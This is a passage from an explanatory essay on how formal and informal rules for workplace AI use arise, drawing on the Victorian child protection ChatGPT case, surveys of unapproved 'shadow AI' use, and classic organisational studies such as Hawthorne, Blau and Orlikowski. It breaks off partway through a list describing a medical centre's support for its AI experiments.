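# How Unplanned Rules for AI Use Form Inside Institutions

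## What formal rules, informal rules and unapproved AI use are

An institution's rules for how staff use artificial intelligence (AI) come partly from written policies and partly from habit. Managers write the policies, while staff work out, mostly without planning to, which tools to use for which tasks, how carefully to check the output and whether to tell anyone. Since late 2022, AI tools have spread through workplaces faster than managers could write policies, so habits have often formed first.

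A case from the Australian state of Victoria shows how the two can differ. In 2023 a child protection worker used ChatGPT to help draft a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The team manager approved the report. About a week later a lawyer for the department noticed odd phrasing and a weak risk assessment. The report listed a toy as one of the parents' strengths, although the toy was itself evidence of risk. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), investigated, and its *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) is the fullest account of the case. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that the worker had entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, which the worker denied.

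The department argued that the worker had broken several provisions of its policy on acceptable use of technology. But it had no specific rules on when staff could use a chatbot, and OVIC thought it unrealistic to expect them to work that out from general guidance. Managers had attended three sessions that touched on the risks in May 2023, but OVIC found no evidence that the department had trained anyone else. The team also had an informal habit of using ChatGPT. Colleagues said that the worker's use of it had been common knowledge for three or four months, possibly longer, and that the worker had shown others how to use it, including with client names. The department could block websites but had not blocked ChatGPT, and the free version sent OpenAI whatever staff typed.

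The department later invoked the policy, but the rule that best fits what the worker did is the habit, together with an open website.

### The terms

The policy belonged to the department's formal structure, which is the written part of an institution, including its offices, procedures, policies and the powers attached to them. The habit belonged to its informal structure, the unwritten relations, habits and expectations among staff. A written rule is a rule in the formal structure, such as a clause in a policy. A de facto rule is the one people follow in practice, whether or not it matches the written rule. In the Victorian team, the de facto rule seems to have been roughly that staff could draft with ChatGPT and nobody would object.

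A norm is a rule of conduct that people in a group expect each other to follow and back with approval or disapproval, so a pattern of behaviour alone is not a norm. It is not clear that the Victorian team had one. Colleagues knew about the ChatGPT use and apparently let it pass, but none admitted to doing the same, and people keep quiet about things they dislike as well as things they accept. The department later reviewed 796 cases that the work unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. This is weak evidence of a shared practice, since the reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a strange passage came from the chatbot or from poor casework.

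A de facto rule can also exist without a norm behind it. By May 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security had blocked ChatGPT for all its employees, according to Mediaite's *Trump's Cyber Chief Uploaded Sensitive Files To ChatGPT*. Such a block shapes what people do whether or not they think it is right.

Unapproved AI use, which the trade press calls "shadow AI", is the use of AI tools for work that the employer has not authorised, or the use of authorised tools in ways nobody has reviewed. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for staff doing the same with cloud storage and other services. In *Shadow IT*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes this mostly to employees struggling to finish a task with the tools they have, and rarely to malice.

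Some cases of unapproved use are clear. In March 2025 a temporary worker at a government agency in New South Wales uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT, which the agency had not authorised. According to NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the upload exposed personal information about 2,031 people. Other cases are harder to classify, such as when the tool is approved but its use is disputed. The acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency obtained special access to ChatGPT in 2025 while the rest of the department had none, and Politico reported in January 2026 that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents. His agency described the permission as "short-term and limited". Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to ask what the limits had been and whether anyone had given the acting head guidance on them.

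Governance, in the broad sense used here, is whatever steers how an institution's members use AI. It includes policies, the people who enforce them, colleagues' expectations and the settings of the tools.

### How the tools spread

Diffusion is the spread of a new tool or practice from person to person over time. The standard account is *Diffusion of Innovations* by the sociologist Everett Rogers, first published in 1962. Rogers divided a bell curve of adoption times into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). The running total of adopters forms an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people can show the tool or practice to others, fastest near the midpoint, and slow again as non-adopters run out. The simple model dF/dt = bF(1 − F) gives the same shape, where F is the share who have adopted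 and b measures how readily adopters win over the rest. Growth in this model is fastest when F is one half.

Kemp (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup, in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, that 52% of US workers used AI in their role by the second quarter of 2026, 30% at least a few times a week and 15% daily. Only 4% used it daily in 2023, according to *AI at Work, Quantified*, a summary of Gallup's polling. If nearly everyone ends up using AI, the 52% puts US workplaces on the steepest part of the adoption curve, while the 15% puts them much nearer the beginning, when early adopters have started and the majority have not. The curve tracks only who uses AI, and two teams that adopted it in the same month can have quite different ideas of what they may do with it.

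Rogers also distinguished adoption that individuals choose from adoption that someone in authority orders. AI at work has involved both, starting with individual choice. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022, and people opened personal accounts. In the Victorian department, nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of the workforce, visited the site on work devices between July and December 2023. The department's chief information officer emailed them in April 2024 to ask what they used it for, and ten replied.

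Some companies quickly banned AI tools. In the best-known case, Samsung learned in spring 2023 that engineers had put source code into ChatGPT, and in May it barred ChatGPT and similar tools from company devices. Suppliers soon offered employers products to buy instead. OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, and in November Microsoft released 365 Copilot, an assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook, to its large customers.

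Blocking websites was no longer enough once AI was built into software that staff already had. In September 2024, OVIC ordered the Victorian department to block child protection staff from using 15 named web tools, including the writing aid Grammarly, and to keep scanning for new ones until November 2026. The department needed a separate control for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the list did not cover AI features in common search engines.

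Since 2025 employers and staff have also started using AI agents, which use software tools and files to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. An agent needs access to accounts and data. In September 2026 the NCSC warned that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent could gain the agent's data, services and privileges, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

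*Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), from the regulator OVIC, began in February 2024 as a statement about ChatGPT alone. OVIC extended it to all public tools in March 2025 and clarified its position on decision-making in June 2026. Under the current version, public bodies should ensure that staff enter no personal information into public tools, and enter other official information only if it is already public or approved for release. Separate guidance covers versions that an agency has bought, so the rules for pasting the same text can depend on which account an employee is using.

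### How common unapproved use is

Published estimates for 2026 of the share of staff who use unapproved AI run from about a third to more than two thirds. The estimate of about a third comes from Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026). *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents results from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations and puts the share at two in three. The NCSC cited 71% in September 2026, but that figure comes from a survey a year older, described in Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations*.

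| Survey | What people reported | Who answered | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, in ways it cannot see | 1,816 professionals in law, tax, audit, compliance and related fields, 62 countries, March–April 2026 | 34% | Sells AI tools to these professions |
| PagerDuty (Janke) | Having used AI at work while believing company policy did not permit it | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of $500 million or more, in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, April 2026 | 66% | Sells a platform with governance features |
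| Microsoft | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 2,003 UK employees, October 2025 | 71% ever, 51% weekly | Sells the approved alternative |

All the sponsors benefit from a large number, including the one that reported the smallest, so commercial interest alone does not explain the gap, and a good part of it comes from wording. Microsoft's 71% includes anyone who has ever used unapproved AI, so a single experiment in 2023 counts. Thomson Reuters describes its result in the present tense and limits it to use the employer cannot see, though its online report does not include the survey question.

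The meaning of "unapproved" also varies. PagerDuty's result depends on what respondents believed about their company's policy, and 29% of those who use AI for work were unsure whether they were allowed to. In Microsoft's survey, 28% said their company provided no approved tool. Any AI use at such a company is unapproved, even if nobody has forbidden it. Public tools are not necessarily unapproved. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026), more than half of professionals said they used public tools such as ChatGPT, well above the 34% who admitted to unsanctioned use.

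It is unclear whom the 66% describes, because Janke gives it once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. Another PagerDuty result is hard to believe. Of those who had used AI outside policy, 48% reported formal consequences such as a warning. If the 66% applies to all respondents, nearly a third of office staff at large companies have received a formal sanction over AI.

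Surveys of unapproved AI use can be checked against Gallup's polling, which asked about AI use of any kind. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* cites a survey by the news site Cybernews in which 59% of more than 1,000 US employees used unapproved AI. Yet according to Kemp, only 52% of US workers use AI in their role at all. Both figures cannot describe the whole workforce, and the likeliest explanation is that the smaller survey included too many AI users. Microsoft's British figures may have the same problem, although the countries differ. They show 51% using unapproved tools every week, while 30% of Americans use any AI that often.

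Other surveys report figures in between. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (Workplace Insight, 2026) covers a poll of 500 British business leaders, 48% of whom knew of or suspected such use. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) noted that the share was 27% among government professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey. The 78% that Microsoft and LinkedIn published in 2024 is still cited, but it was the share of AI users who brought their own tools to work, not the share of all employees.

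A third is probably the best estimate of the share of professionals who regularly use unapproved AI tools, though staff who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it from a pollster. A majority of office workers at large companies have plausibly used such tools at least once. Among all workers, at least in the United States, the share who have used them must be lower than the roughly half who use AI at all.

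### Four views of where the rules come from

On any of these estimates, a great many people use AI under rules that their employer did not write. Researchers and practitioners give different accounts of who did:

- Work groups make the rules, because colleagues copy and correct each other until the team has a settled idea of what is acceptable.
- Managers make them, through what they use themselves, reward and choose to overlook.
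- Written policies are mainly for outsiders such as regulators, clients and courts, so a lasting gap between policy and practice (known as decoupling) is normal.
- The tools and their suppliers make the rules, since access, default settings and built-in features decide what staff can easily do.

The accounts overlap, and the Victorian case offers some support for each, but they predict different things. They disagree about whether written policies and usage targets change what people do. If policies are for outsiders, they should change little, whereas targets that managers care about should change a lot. The accounts also disagree about whether a group can have a norm about AI use that its members hide from each other. They differ on safety too, because a team that corrects its own mistakes might develop sensible habits, while a team that gets away with shortcuts might take bigger ones.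 Finally, they imply different answers about how fast norms settle and whether anyone can still change them. Habits that colleagues enforce may become fixed within months, while habits that follow the software could change with the next update.

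## The view that work groups make the rules

According to this view, work groups make the rules because no policy covers every task that staff might give a chatbot, and few managers know what those tasks are. Colleagues are closer to the work and bear the consequences when a careless draft lands on their desk or an unusually fast worker makes them look slow. They therefore have reasons to agree on what is acceptable, and they can enforce it every day with a joke, a complaint or a refusal to help. The view also holds that a written policy has force only once the group has worked out what it means in practice. Most of the evidence predates AI and comes from researchers who spent months inside workplaces recording what people did.

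### An output limit and a ban on asking colleagues

Western Electric ran a series of studies at its Hawthorne telephone equipment plant in Chicago from 1924 into the Depression. In one of them, from November 1931 to May 1932, an observer sat in a room with 14 men who wired, soldered and inspected banks of terminals for telephone exchanges. *Management and the Worker* (Roethlisberger and Dickson, 1939) is the standard account.

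Pay depended partly on the whole group's output, so every man stood to gain if everyone worked faster. Management's standard was 7,312 connections a day, but the wiremen considered two finished units a fair day's work, which meant 6,000 to 6,600 connections depending on the type. Many slowed down in the afternoon once they were close to that total. They called a man who did much more a "rate-buster" and a man who did much less a "chiseler". They ridiculed offenders or punched them on the upper arm, which they called "binging". They also evened out the figures they reported, so that good and bad days looked much the same. Ability did not explain who was fast. The slowest wireman ranked first in the group on an intelligence test and third on a dexterity test.

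The men said that if they produced more, the company would cut the rate or lay people off. Roethlisberger and Dickson found that none of them had experienced this, and concluded that the limit on output mainly protected the group from outside interference. That conclusion is open to doubt, since orders were collapsing and it made sense to make the work last. Under either explanation, the group set the limit itself. Talking About Organizations' *Management & the Worker*, the notes to a podcast on organisation theory, describes an informal structure that often went against the company's wishes and, at least in theory, against the workers' own economic interests.

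Many social scientists distrust the Hawthorne studies, but Brannigan and Zwerman (2001), in *The Real "Hawthorne Effect"*, trace most of the criticism to the relay-assembly test rather than the bank-wiring room. In that test, five women produced more and more relays, supposedly because of the attention they received. Critics argued that money explained the rise better. According to Brannigan and Zwerman, attention had no such effect in the bank-wiring room, and senior executives almost suppressed the book about the studies because they were alarmed by its claim that management could barely control output there.

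The bank-wiring study covered only one room of 14 men, and the relay test shows how a company can deal with such a group. When two of the women in that test seemed to be holding back deliberately, the company returned them to the shop floor and replaced them. One of the replacements was outstandingly productive from the start.

In *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955), the sociologist Peter Blau described agents he had observed habitually breaking a written rule at a federal agency. The agents inspected firms for breaches of the law, and the agency told them to take difficult questions to their supervisor and not to each other. But the supervisor also rated their work, and an agent who asked a lot of questions might look incompetent, so they asked colleagues instead. Blau analysed this as an exchange. The agent who asked got an answer without exposing his difficulty to the boss, and the agent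 who answered lost time but gained standing. Asking the same expert repeatedly put an agent in that expert's debt, so agents of similar skill tended to pair off. Blau thought the forbidden consultations improved the agents' decisions, partly because people who knew they could ask were less anxious.

The same agents had a less admirable rule about bribes. The agency required them to report any offer, but the agents expected each other to turn the bribe down and say nothing, and they ostracised a colleague who reported one. Their silence shielded offenders, although the same group had improved its casework by breaking a different written rule.

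### How group norms arise

The management scholar Feldman (1984) argued that a group is likely to police a behaviour only if doing so helps the group survive, makes its members more predictable, spares people embarrassment or expresses the group's central values. The wiremen believed their output limit protected their jobs and let each man know what to expect of the others. By the same reasoning, colleagues should care little if someone uses AI to tidy a spreadsheet, but a good deal if that person sends them a long AI-written report that nobody has read.

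Feldman also described four ways norms arise, all of which have counterparts in AI use. Interviews with professionals provide several examples. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who used generative AI for work at least once a week for their paper *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*.

- A supervisor or colleague may state the rule. One social media manager tells newcomers not to rely on AI too much while they are developing their own creative skills, but thinks that experienced staff may of course use it.
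- A critical event in the group's history may leave a rule behind. In 2023 a US judge fined two lawyers who had filed court citations that ChatGPT had made up. A firm that goes through something like this will probably check every citation afterwards, whatever its policy requires.
- The first way of doing something may stick, which Feldman called primacy. When one software architect's team began using an AI assistant, its members compared notes at weekly meetings. He learned there that it could write unit tests, which are small automatic checks on pieces of code, and he went on to look into it. The Victorian child protection worker who showed colleagues how to use ChatGPT may also have set a first pattern.
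- People may carry a habit over from an earlier setting. A university lecturer keeps words such as "delves" and "underscores" out of his own writing because guidelines for spotting AI in students' work list them as signs. A professor of digital business does not chat about her use of AI because she would not chat about her use of Excel.

The last two people started with opposite assumptions. The lecturer's habit comes from marking, where signs of AI suggest a student has cheated. The professor treats a chatbot as office software. Two people like this in one department could each think their own rule was too obvious to mention.

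These examples only illustrate Feldman's routes, because each comes from one person's account and nobody asked the colleagues whether they shared the expectation. Feldman's list also partly supports the rival view that managers make the rules, since one of the routes is a statement by a supervisor.

### The same tool, different rules

The wiremen and the federal agents were doing familiar work, whereas AI is a new tool. The classic evidence on new tools comes from hospitals. In the early 1980s the organisational researcher Stephen Barley observed two radiology departments as they started using identical computed tomography (CT) scanners, which build cross-sectional images by computer. He called the hospitals Urban and Suburban.

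Radiologists, who are doctors, had traditionally given the orders and known more than the technologists who operated the machines. Talking About Organizations explains that Barley expected CT to upset this pattern by bringing in technologists with new computer-based skills, and that he wanted to know how the pattern would change and what would replace it.

At both Suburban and Urban, radiologists and technologists came to divide decisions about scans in ways nobody had designed. At Suburban, some of the technologists already knew CT and most of the radiologists did not. Technologists sometimes explained to a doctor, as tactfully as they could, what an image showed. This made the radiologists uncomfortable and they began to stay away from the scanner, so the technologists ended up running routine scans on their own judgement. At Urban, the technologists were mostly beginners. Radiologists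 gave them constant instructions, sometimes reversed those instructions, and kept more of the decisions for themselves.

Hunter's *Same technology, different outcome* (2010) calls Barley's 1986 article the seminal study in a line of research reporting that one technology can have very different consequences in highly similar organisations. Hunter also reinterpreted Barley's original data. Even if Barley's findings are taken at face value, a comparison of two hospitals cannot show whether the differences came from what staff worked out between them or from who was on the staff to begin with. If Suburban's technologists won their independence because they arrived knowing CT, the people who chose them helped bring it about.

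In *Using Technology and Constituting Structures* (2000), the organisational scholar Wanda Orlikowski used the term technology-in-practice for the pattern of use that a group settles into with a tool, as distinct from the tool's design. People's skills, workplace habits and ideas about what the tool is for shape which features they use and which they ignore. After enough repetition, colleagues expect each other to use the tool that way and newcomers learn to do the same. The pattern lasts until people start using the tool differently.

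Orlikowski compared organisations that all used Notes, a program for sharing documents and discussions. Consultants at one large firm shared almost nothing through it. The firm made them compete for promotion and expected them to bill clients for their hours, so they had little reason to share what they knew or to spend time they couldn't bill learning the software. Technical support staff at the same firm, whose jobs rewarded cooperation, used Notes to solve problems together. Orlikowski wrote that limited use like the consultants' led to "reinforcement and preservation of the structural status quo".

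Orlikowski had earlier spent two years studying customer support staff at a software company. AcaWiki's *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, a summary of her 1996 article on that company, describes five phases of change in which much of the new practice was unanticipated. Staff started by logging customers' calls in a shared database. Then they began reading each other's entries, wrote their own more carefully because colleagues would see them, and offered help without being asked. Orlikowski thought these habits were specific to the company, but that the process of continual small adaptation was probably general.

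If Orlikowski is right, two teams with the same AI licence should develop different rules, and the differences should reflect what each workplace already rewards. Team members who compete with each other would tend to keep good prompts to themselves. A team that already shares templates would probably share prompts too.

### When the team is stricter than the boss

Rules made by staff can be looser or stricter than rules made by managers. The wiremen's limit was looser than management's standard. *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), by the communication scholar James Barker, describes a case in which staff made stricter rules. He studied a small American manufacturer of circuit boards, which he called ISE, that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams in 1988.

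The teams began by discussing what being a good member meant, using a vision statement written by the company's leadership. They agreed on values such as taking personal responsibility and getting orders to customers on time. When the company then hired workers who had missed these discussions, the longer-serving members turned the values into rules and expected the newcomers to obey them. Within a few years the teams had written rules, including strict ones on attendance, and members could be dismissed for breaking them. One worker told Barker that he could relax under the old system when the boss was away, but now the whole team was around him, watching. Barker concluded that the teams controlled their members more tightly than the supervisors had, and that this control was harder to resist because the members had created it themselves.

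ISE's management had created the teams and supplied the values they started from. The teams' rules eventually became formal, so the written rules were partly a record of norms that already existed.

Xia and colleagues found a milder, nonviolent version of the wiremen's enforcement in an office. Their study excluded anyone whose employer explicitly prohibited AI, but one interviewee, who writes bids for a marketing agency, still challenges colleagues whenever their text looks to her like raw chatbot output. She asks with a laugh whether they have just put the question into AI, and she told the researchers that she wants her colleagues to know she can tell. Her standard is stricter than mere permission to use the tool.

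### How professionals learn what is acceptable

Xia and colleagues' other interviews suggest that people depend heavily on colleagues to learn what AI is for. A copywriter said that several people trying out tools and comparing results worked things out much faster than one person struggling alone. An accountant checks AI answers with senior staff or colleagues before relying on them. An HR officer goes through her AI-assisted work with her supervisor, who is not keen on AI. She has also been encouraging him to persuade his bosses to allow more of it.

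But the interviewees also valued the ability to remove every sign of AI from their work. Fear of judgement explains some of this, and according to experiments on disclosure, the fear is reasonable. One trainee solicitor avoided mentioning AI to older colleagues who would tell her to look in the books. Others thought text that obviously came from a chatbot was poor work, and saw an expert as someone who could edit it until nobody noticed.

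The researchers point out that this makes it harder for colleagues to learn from each other. One interviewee, who works in social media and HR, used AI to solve a colleague's Excel problem and let her go on thinking he was a genius. A marketing coordinator knew that other parts of her company used AI only because she had seen it on people's screens. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone at her workplace used AI but didn't tell each other because the policies were still in draft. Xia and colleagues interviewed people individually, so they could record what each person thought colleagues expected but could not check it with those colleagues. This limitation matters for the cybersecurity engineer's account, because she may be wrong about everyone else.

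Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed a smaller group for longer. Their first cohort was eight final-year Master's students at Sciences Po in Paris who also worked as interns, research assistants or consultants. Over seven months from September 2024, the students attended group sessions, kept written notes and shared 600 chatbot conversations. The sessions took place away from their workplaces so they could speak freely.

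The students made rules for themselves about what to delegate and how much to check. Several preferred tasks that were easy to verify, such as code, because they could see whether it ran. One separated tasks that needed his own agency from tasks that did not. Another had planned to do a piece of research without ChatGPT, but she got stuck, asked it for help and then found it hard to stop. She called this a slippery slope. Some rules were closer to superstition. One student liked to end his prompts by telling the chatbot that the task was very important for his work. He could not tell whether this improved the answers, but it made him feel that he had put in enough effort.

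Alcaras and Ricci argue that the work of making a general-purpose system usable for a particular job, which they call "configuration work", falls on the individual. In earlier kinds of automation, managers or engineers broke the work into steps that a machine could handle. With a chatbot, each worker does this alone, after the system has been built. The students' rules were mostly private, which is a difficulty for the view that groups make the rules. But the rules had social sources, because the students took their ideas of what AI was good at from the media, friends and colleagues, and they delegated the tasks that their professions had already standardised, such as formatting references.

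In the sessions, one student admitted that she asked ChatGPT for a short script before making phone calls, to calm her nerves, and called this sort of thing "silly work". The researchers had already found similar uses in other students' private logs. The students therefore shared a practice before they had a name for it, and they discovered this only in a meeting that outsiders had organised. In an office without such meetings, every worker could follow the same private rule without it becoming a norm.

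Eight students at an elite school are a narrow sample, and Alcaras and Ricci did not observe the offices where the students worked. The students used the chatbots of 2024 and early 2025, so some of their complaints about unreliable answers are out of date, but their reasons for not telling colleagues probably still apply.

### Private chats and shared norms

The main objection to the work-group view is that its best evidence comes from work that colleagues could see. The wiremen sat in one room and could count each other's units. Blau's agents consulted in an open office. Orlikowski's support staff read each other's entries in a shared database, and Barker's workers stood side by side on a production line. A group can enforce a norm only if someone notices when a member breaks it, and the norm gets stronger each time members see others follow it. A conversation with a chatbot, however, takes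 place on one person's screen, and colleagues would normally see no trace of it.

In *Generative AI and the social fabric of organizations* (2025), Mousavi and Huysman argue that AI may also reduce the contact that norms depend on. They point out that a chatbot can help with almost any task, gives plausible answers whose quality is hard to predict, and adapts closely to each user. They argue that without intervention these features could interrupt the flow of expertise, trust and collegiality between employees, as AI takes on the roles of "polymath", "oracle" and "siren". They do not think this is inevitable, and describe an alternative in which organisations deliberately build AI into everyday shared work so that it strengthens the ties between colleagues. Their essay presents both as possible futures and does not measure how often either occurs.

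Alcaras and Ricci's interviews illustrate this worry. One student, a legal intern, liked ChatGPT because she could ask it anything at any hour, including questions she would feel stupid asking another person, without being judged. Blau's agents similarly wanted to hide what they did not know from their boss, so they asked colleagues, and the office's unwritten rules grew out of those conversations. The intern can now avoid asking colleagues too. If enough people do that, the exchange Blau described stops, and the group loses its main way of finding out how its members handle difficult cases.

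A randomised experiment at a European technology services firm, with 316 employees in 42 teams, suggests that AI does not always have this effect. Some teams received an AI assistant that drew on the firm's knowledge, while the others worked as usual. After three months, employees with the assistant had become more central in the firm's networks of collaboration and knowledge sharing than employees without it. Technical specialists became more sought after for their knowledge, while sales staff gained most in the number of projects they completed. This is much stronger evidence on contact between colleagues than an essay or a handful of interviews. But the firm gave the assistant to whole teams, so nobody had to hide it. The experiment therefore fits Mousavi and Huysman's hopeful scenario, and it does not show what happens when staff use personal accounts that nobody talks about.

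Another reply is that people use chatbots in private but hand over the results. The bid writer recognised AI text in her colleagues' drafts. A software engineer in the same study said that ChatGPT's code is recognisable because it has more comments than developers normally write. Colleagues can therefore have norms about finished work, such as how much editing an AI draft needs before anyone else should have to read it. These norms may weaken as AI output becomes harder to recognise, which one interviewee already found difficult.

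Colleagues have much less chance to correct what people put into the chatbot. Nobody reading a well-edited report can tell whether its author pasted a client's name into the chatbot, or checked the facts or only the style. In the Victorian department, colleagues knew about the client names because the worker had shown them. Work groups probably set many of the rules about what AI-assisted work should look like, but the view that they also set the rules on data and checking is well supported only for teams whose members let each other see how they use the tool.

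## The view that managers make the rules

Colleagues can enforce rules only about the AI use they can see, and managers probably see less of it than colleagues do. But managers decide which tools to pay for, what to forbid, what to overlook and what to reward. On this view, a habit that looks spontaneous lasts only as long as those decisions allow it.

*Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), by the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, describes an American gypsum plant where the customs depended on one manager's leniency. A newcomer might have thought they came from the men. Supervisors seldom enforced the rules, and the men could switch jobs, mend their own belongings with company materials and recover from an injury in the sample room. After the manager died in 1948, his successor restricted job changes, stopped the private repairs, tightened supervision and made discipline formal.

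The Victorian child protection team's use of ChatGPT similarly depended on the department, which could have blocked the website but left it open. Some customs are less fragile, such as the Hawthorne wiremen's output limit, which they kept even though management had set a higher standard.

### The principal-agent argument

Economists have a general account of why managers cannot simply order people to work well. In a principal-agent relationship, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent). Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, explained that problems arise when the two have different goals, usually over how much effort the agent should make, and only the agent knows what he or she did. A principal who pays for effort without checking that the agent made it may not get any.

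Chatbots make it harder for the principal to know how much work went into a report, because a detailed, fluent one is no longer a sign that somebody spent days on the material.

Suppose that checking an AI draft takes an hour and catches every error, and that one draft in twenty contains a serious error that would take the firm 100 hours to fix. Checking then saves the firm five hours per draft on average (100 × 1/20). But the employee decides whether to check. Suppose the manager traces only one error in ten to its author, and the author would give up 50 hours of free time to avoid the reprimand. Skipping the check is then as bad for the employee as losing a quarter of an hour on average (50 × 1/20 × 1/10). That is less than the hour the check takes, so an employee who cares only about his own time skips it.

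The firm gains from the check when c < pD, where c is the time the check takes, p is the chance of an error, and D is the damage to the firm. The employee gains from it when c < pqL, where q is the chance that the manager traces the error and L is the employee's loss if that happens.

The manager has three ways to close the gap:

- Monitoring raises q. In the example, the manager would have to trace at least four errors in ten before checking was worth the employee's while. Eisenhardt's examples of monitoring are budgeting systems, cost accounting and extra layers of management, all of which cost money.
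- Incentives raise L, or add a reward for good results. The drawback is that results depend partly on luck. A careful employee might lose a bonus over an error that any reader would have missed.
- Shared rules work through what the employee wants. Someone who would be ashamed to send a client an unchecked draft already counts part of D as a personal loss. Eisenhardt noted that firms can encourage this through the people they hire and how they train them.

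Which of these suits a job depends on the task. Eisenhardt drew on a grid by the management scholar William Ouchi:

| | Manager can specify the steps | Manager cannot specify the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Check either the steps or the results | Reward results |
| Results are hard to measure | Check the steps | Rely on shared values |

Eisenhardt tested part of this by studying how 54 shops paid their sales staff. The form of pay was strongly related to how fully the steps of the job could be specified in advance.

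AI use falls into more than one cell. Any employer can count how many people open an approved tool. A company that supplies its own chatbot can often record every prompt as well, which is one reason to supply it. But the record ends when the employee copies the answer. In most professional work, nobody can specify how a person should read that answer or easily measure how well they read it. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to consulting firms whose staff concealed their use of ChatGPT.

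### How much depends on the employer

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the largest study of what employers do about chatbots and how much their staff then use them. It analysed a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. Workers reported that about 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, 21% allowed it and 6% prohibited it.

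Where employers did not encourage chatbot use, provide a company chatbot, or offer training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work at least once and 7% used one daily. Where employers only encouraged use, the figures were 76% and 18%. Where they only offered training, 69% of workers had used a chatbot, and where they only provided a company chatbot, 57% had. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one and 28% used one daily.

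These figures compare workers in the same occupation and of similar age, gender and experience, but they do not establish cause, and Humlum and Vestergaard call them descriptive. An employer may encourage AI because its staff are already using it. Keen users may also notice encouragement that their colleagues miss, though this is less of a concern because the pattern held when the researchers relied on coworkers' reports of the employer's policy.

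They also found that observable characteristics of firms explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Employers that looked alike on these measures had made quite different choices, so encouragement seems to be more a decision than a by-product of a firm's size or productivity.

The 41% figure counts against the view that managers make the rules, because those workers had tried a chatbot without any help from their employer. But daily use was four times as common with all three initiatives as with none, while the share who had ever tried a chatbot was only a little over twice as high. Managers may matter less for whether people try AI than for whether they use it routinely.

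Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the workers, chosen at random, received Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than they otherwise would have, and this effect is causal because access was random. But workers were not randomly assigned to firms, so the findings about differences between firms are only correlations.

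Those correlations are still large. Every firm had volunteered to be an early adopter, yet average use among licence holders ranged from 6.3% of weeks at one firm to 75% at another. A worker's firm alone explained 25.6% of the variation in use, compared with 11.8% for the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents, and about 4.5% for industry.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that training or management practices, which they could not observe, may account for the differences between firms. But any customs that staff across a company had developed around Copilot would also be part of the 25.6% of variation between firms. The share of a worker's colleagues who had Copilot explained almost none of the variation, but this is weak evidence against the work-group view. The median worker had only one close colleague with a licence, so most teams had little chance to develop customs.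 Nearly three quarters of the variation was between people at the same firm.

The time people spent in meetings also did not change in the experiment, although they used Copilot there more than anywhere else. The researchers think the most likely reason is that a person can change how they handle email without their colleagues' agreement, but needs it to hold shorter or fewer meetings. A manager could presumably impose a change to meetings more quickly than a team could negotiate it, but the experiment did not test this.

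Copilot was new in 2023 and 2024, and few people knew how to use it, so differences between firms might have been temporary. More recent data suggest they have lasted. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) analyses ChatGPT Enterprise records up to March 2026 and finds that firms still differ widely in how fast and how broadly they adopt AI and in what they use it for.

### A medical centre and a law firm

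Katherine Kellogg of MIT, Batia Wiesenfeld of New York University and Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford make the most detailed case for the importance of managers. They spent two years comparing an American academic medical centre with a corporate law firm, which they call NE Health and LegalCo. MIT Sloan's *Why some organizations turn AI experiments into business value* (2026) summarises the results.

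Both organisations gave staff a secure environment for testing AI, trained them and encouraged them to develop tools that the whole organisation could use. Teams at NE Health worked on discharge summaries that patients could understand, and teams at LegalCo worked on legal research. The researchers found no meaningful differences in readiness for AI, access to the technology, regulatory constraints or how well AI suited the problems. Yet NE Health ended up using 141 organisation-wide AI tools, while LegalCo used three. More than 80% of the LegalCo experts who had joined the work dropped out.

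The experts, the professionals who knew the work the tools were for, had taken on more than they expected. They had to find out by trial and error what AI could reliably do, review its output with colleagues in other departments, and adapt their tools each time the underlying models changed. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg point out in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here’s How to Support Them* that people did this on top of demanding workloads. Nobody at LegalCo openly refused, but Kellogg described "people quietly stepping back" from the everyday testing until the firm's projects lost momentum.

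NE Health provided four kinds of support:

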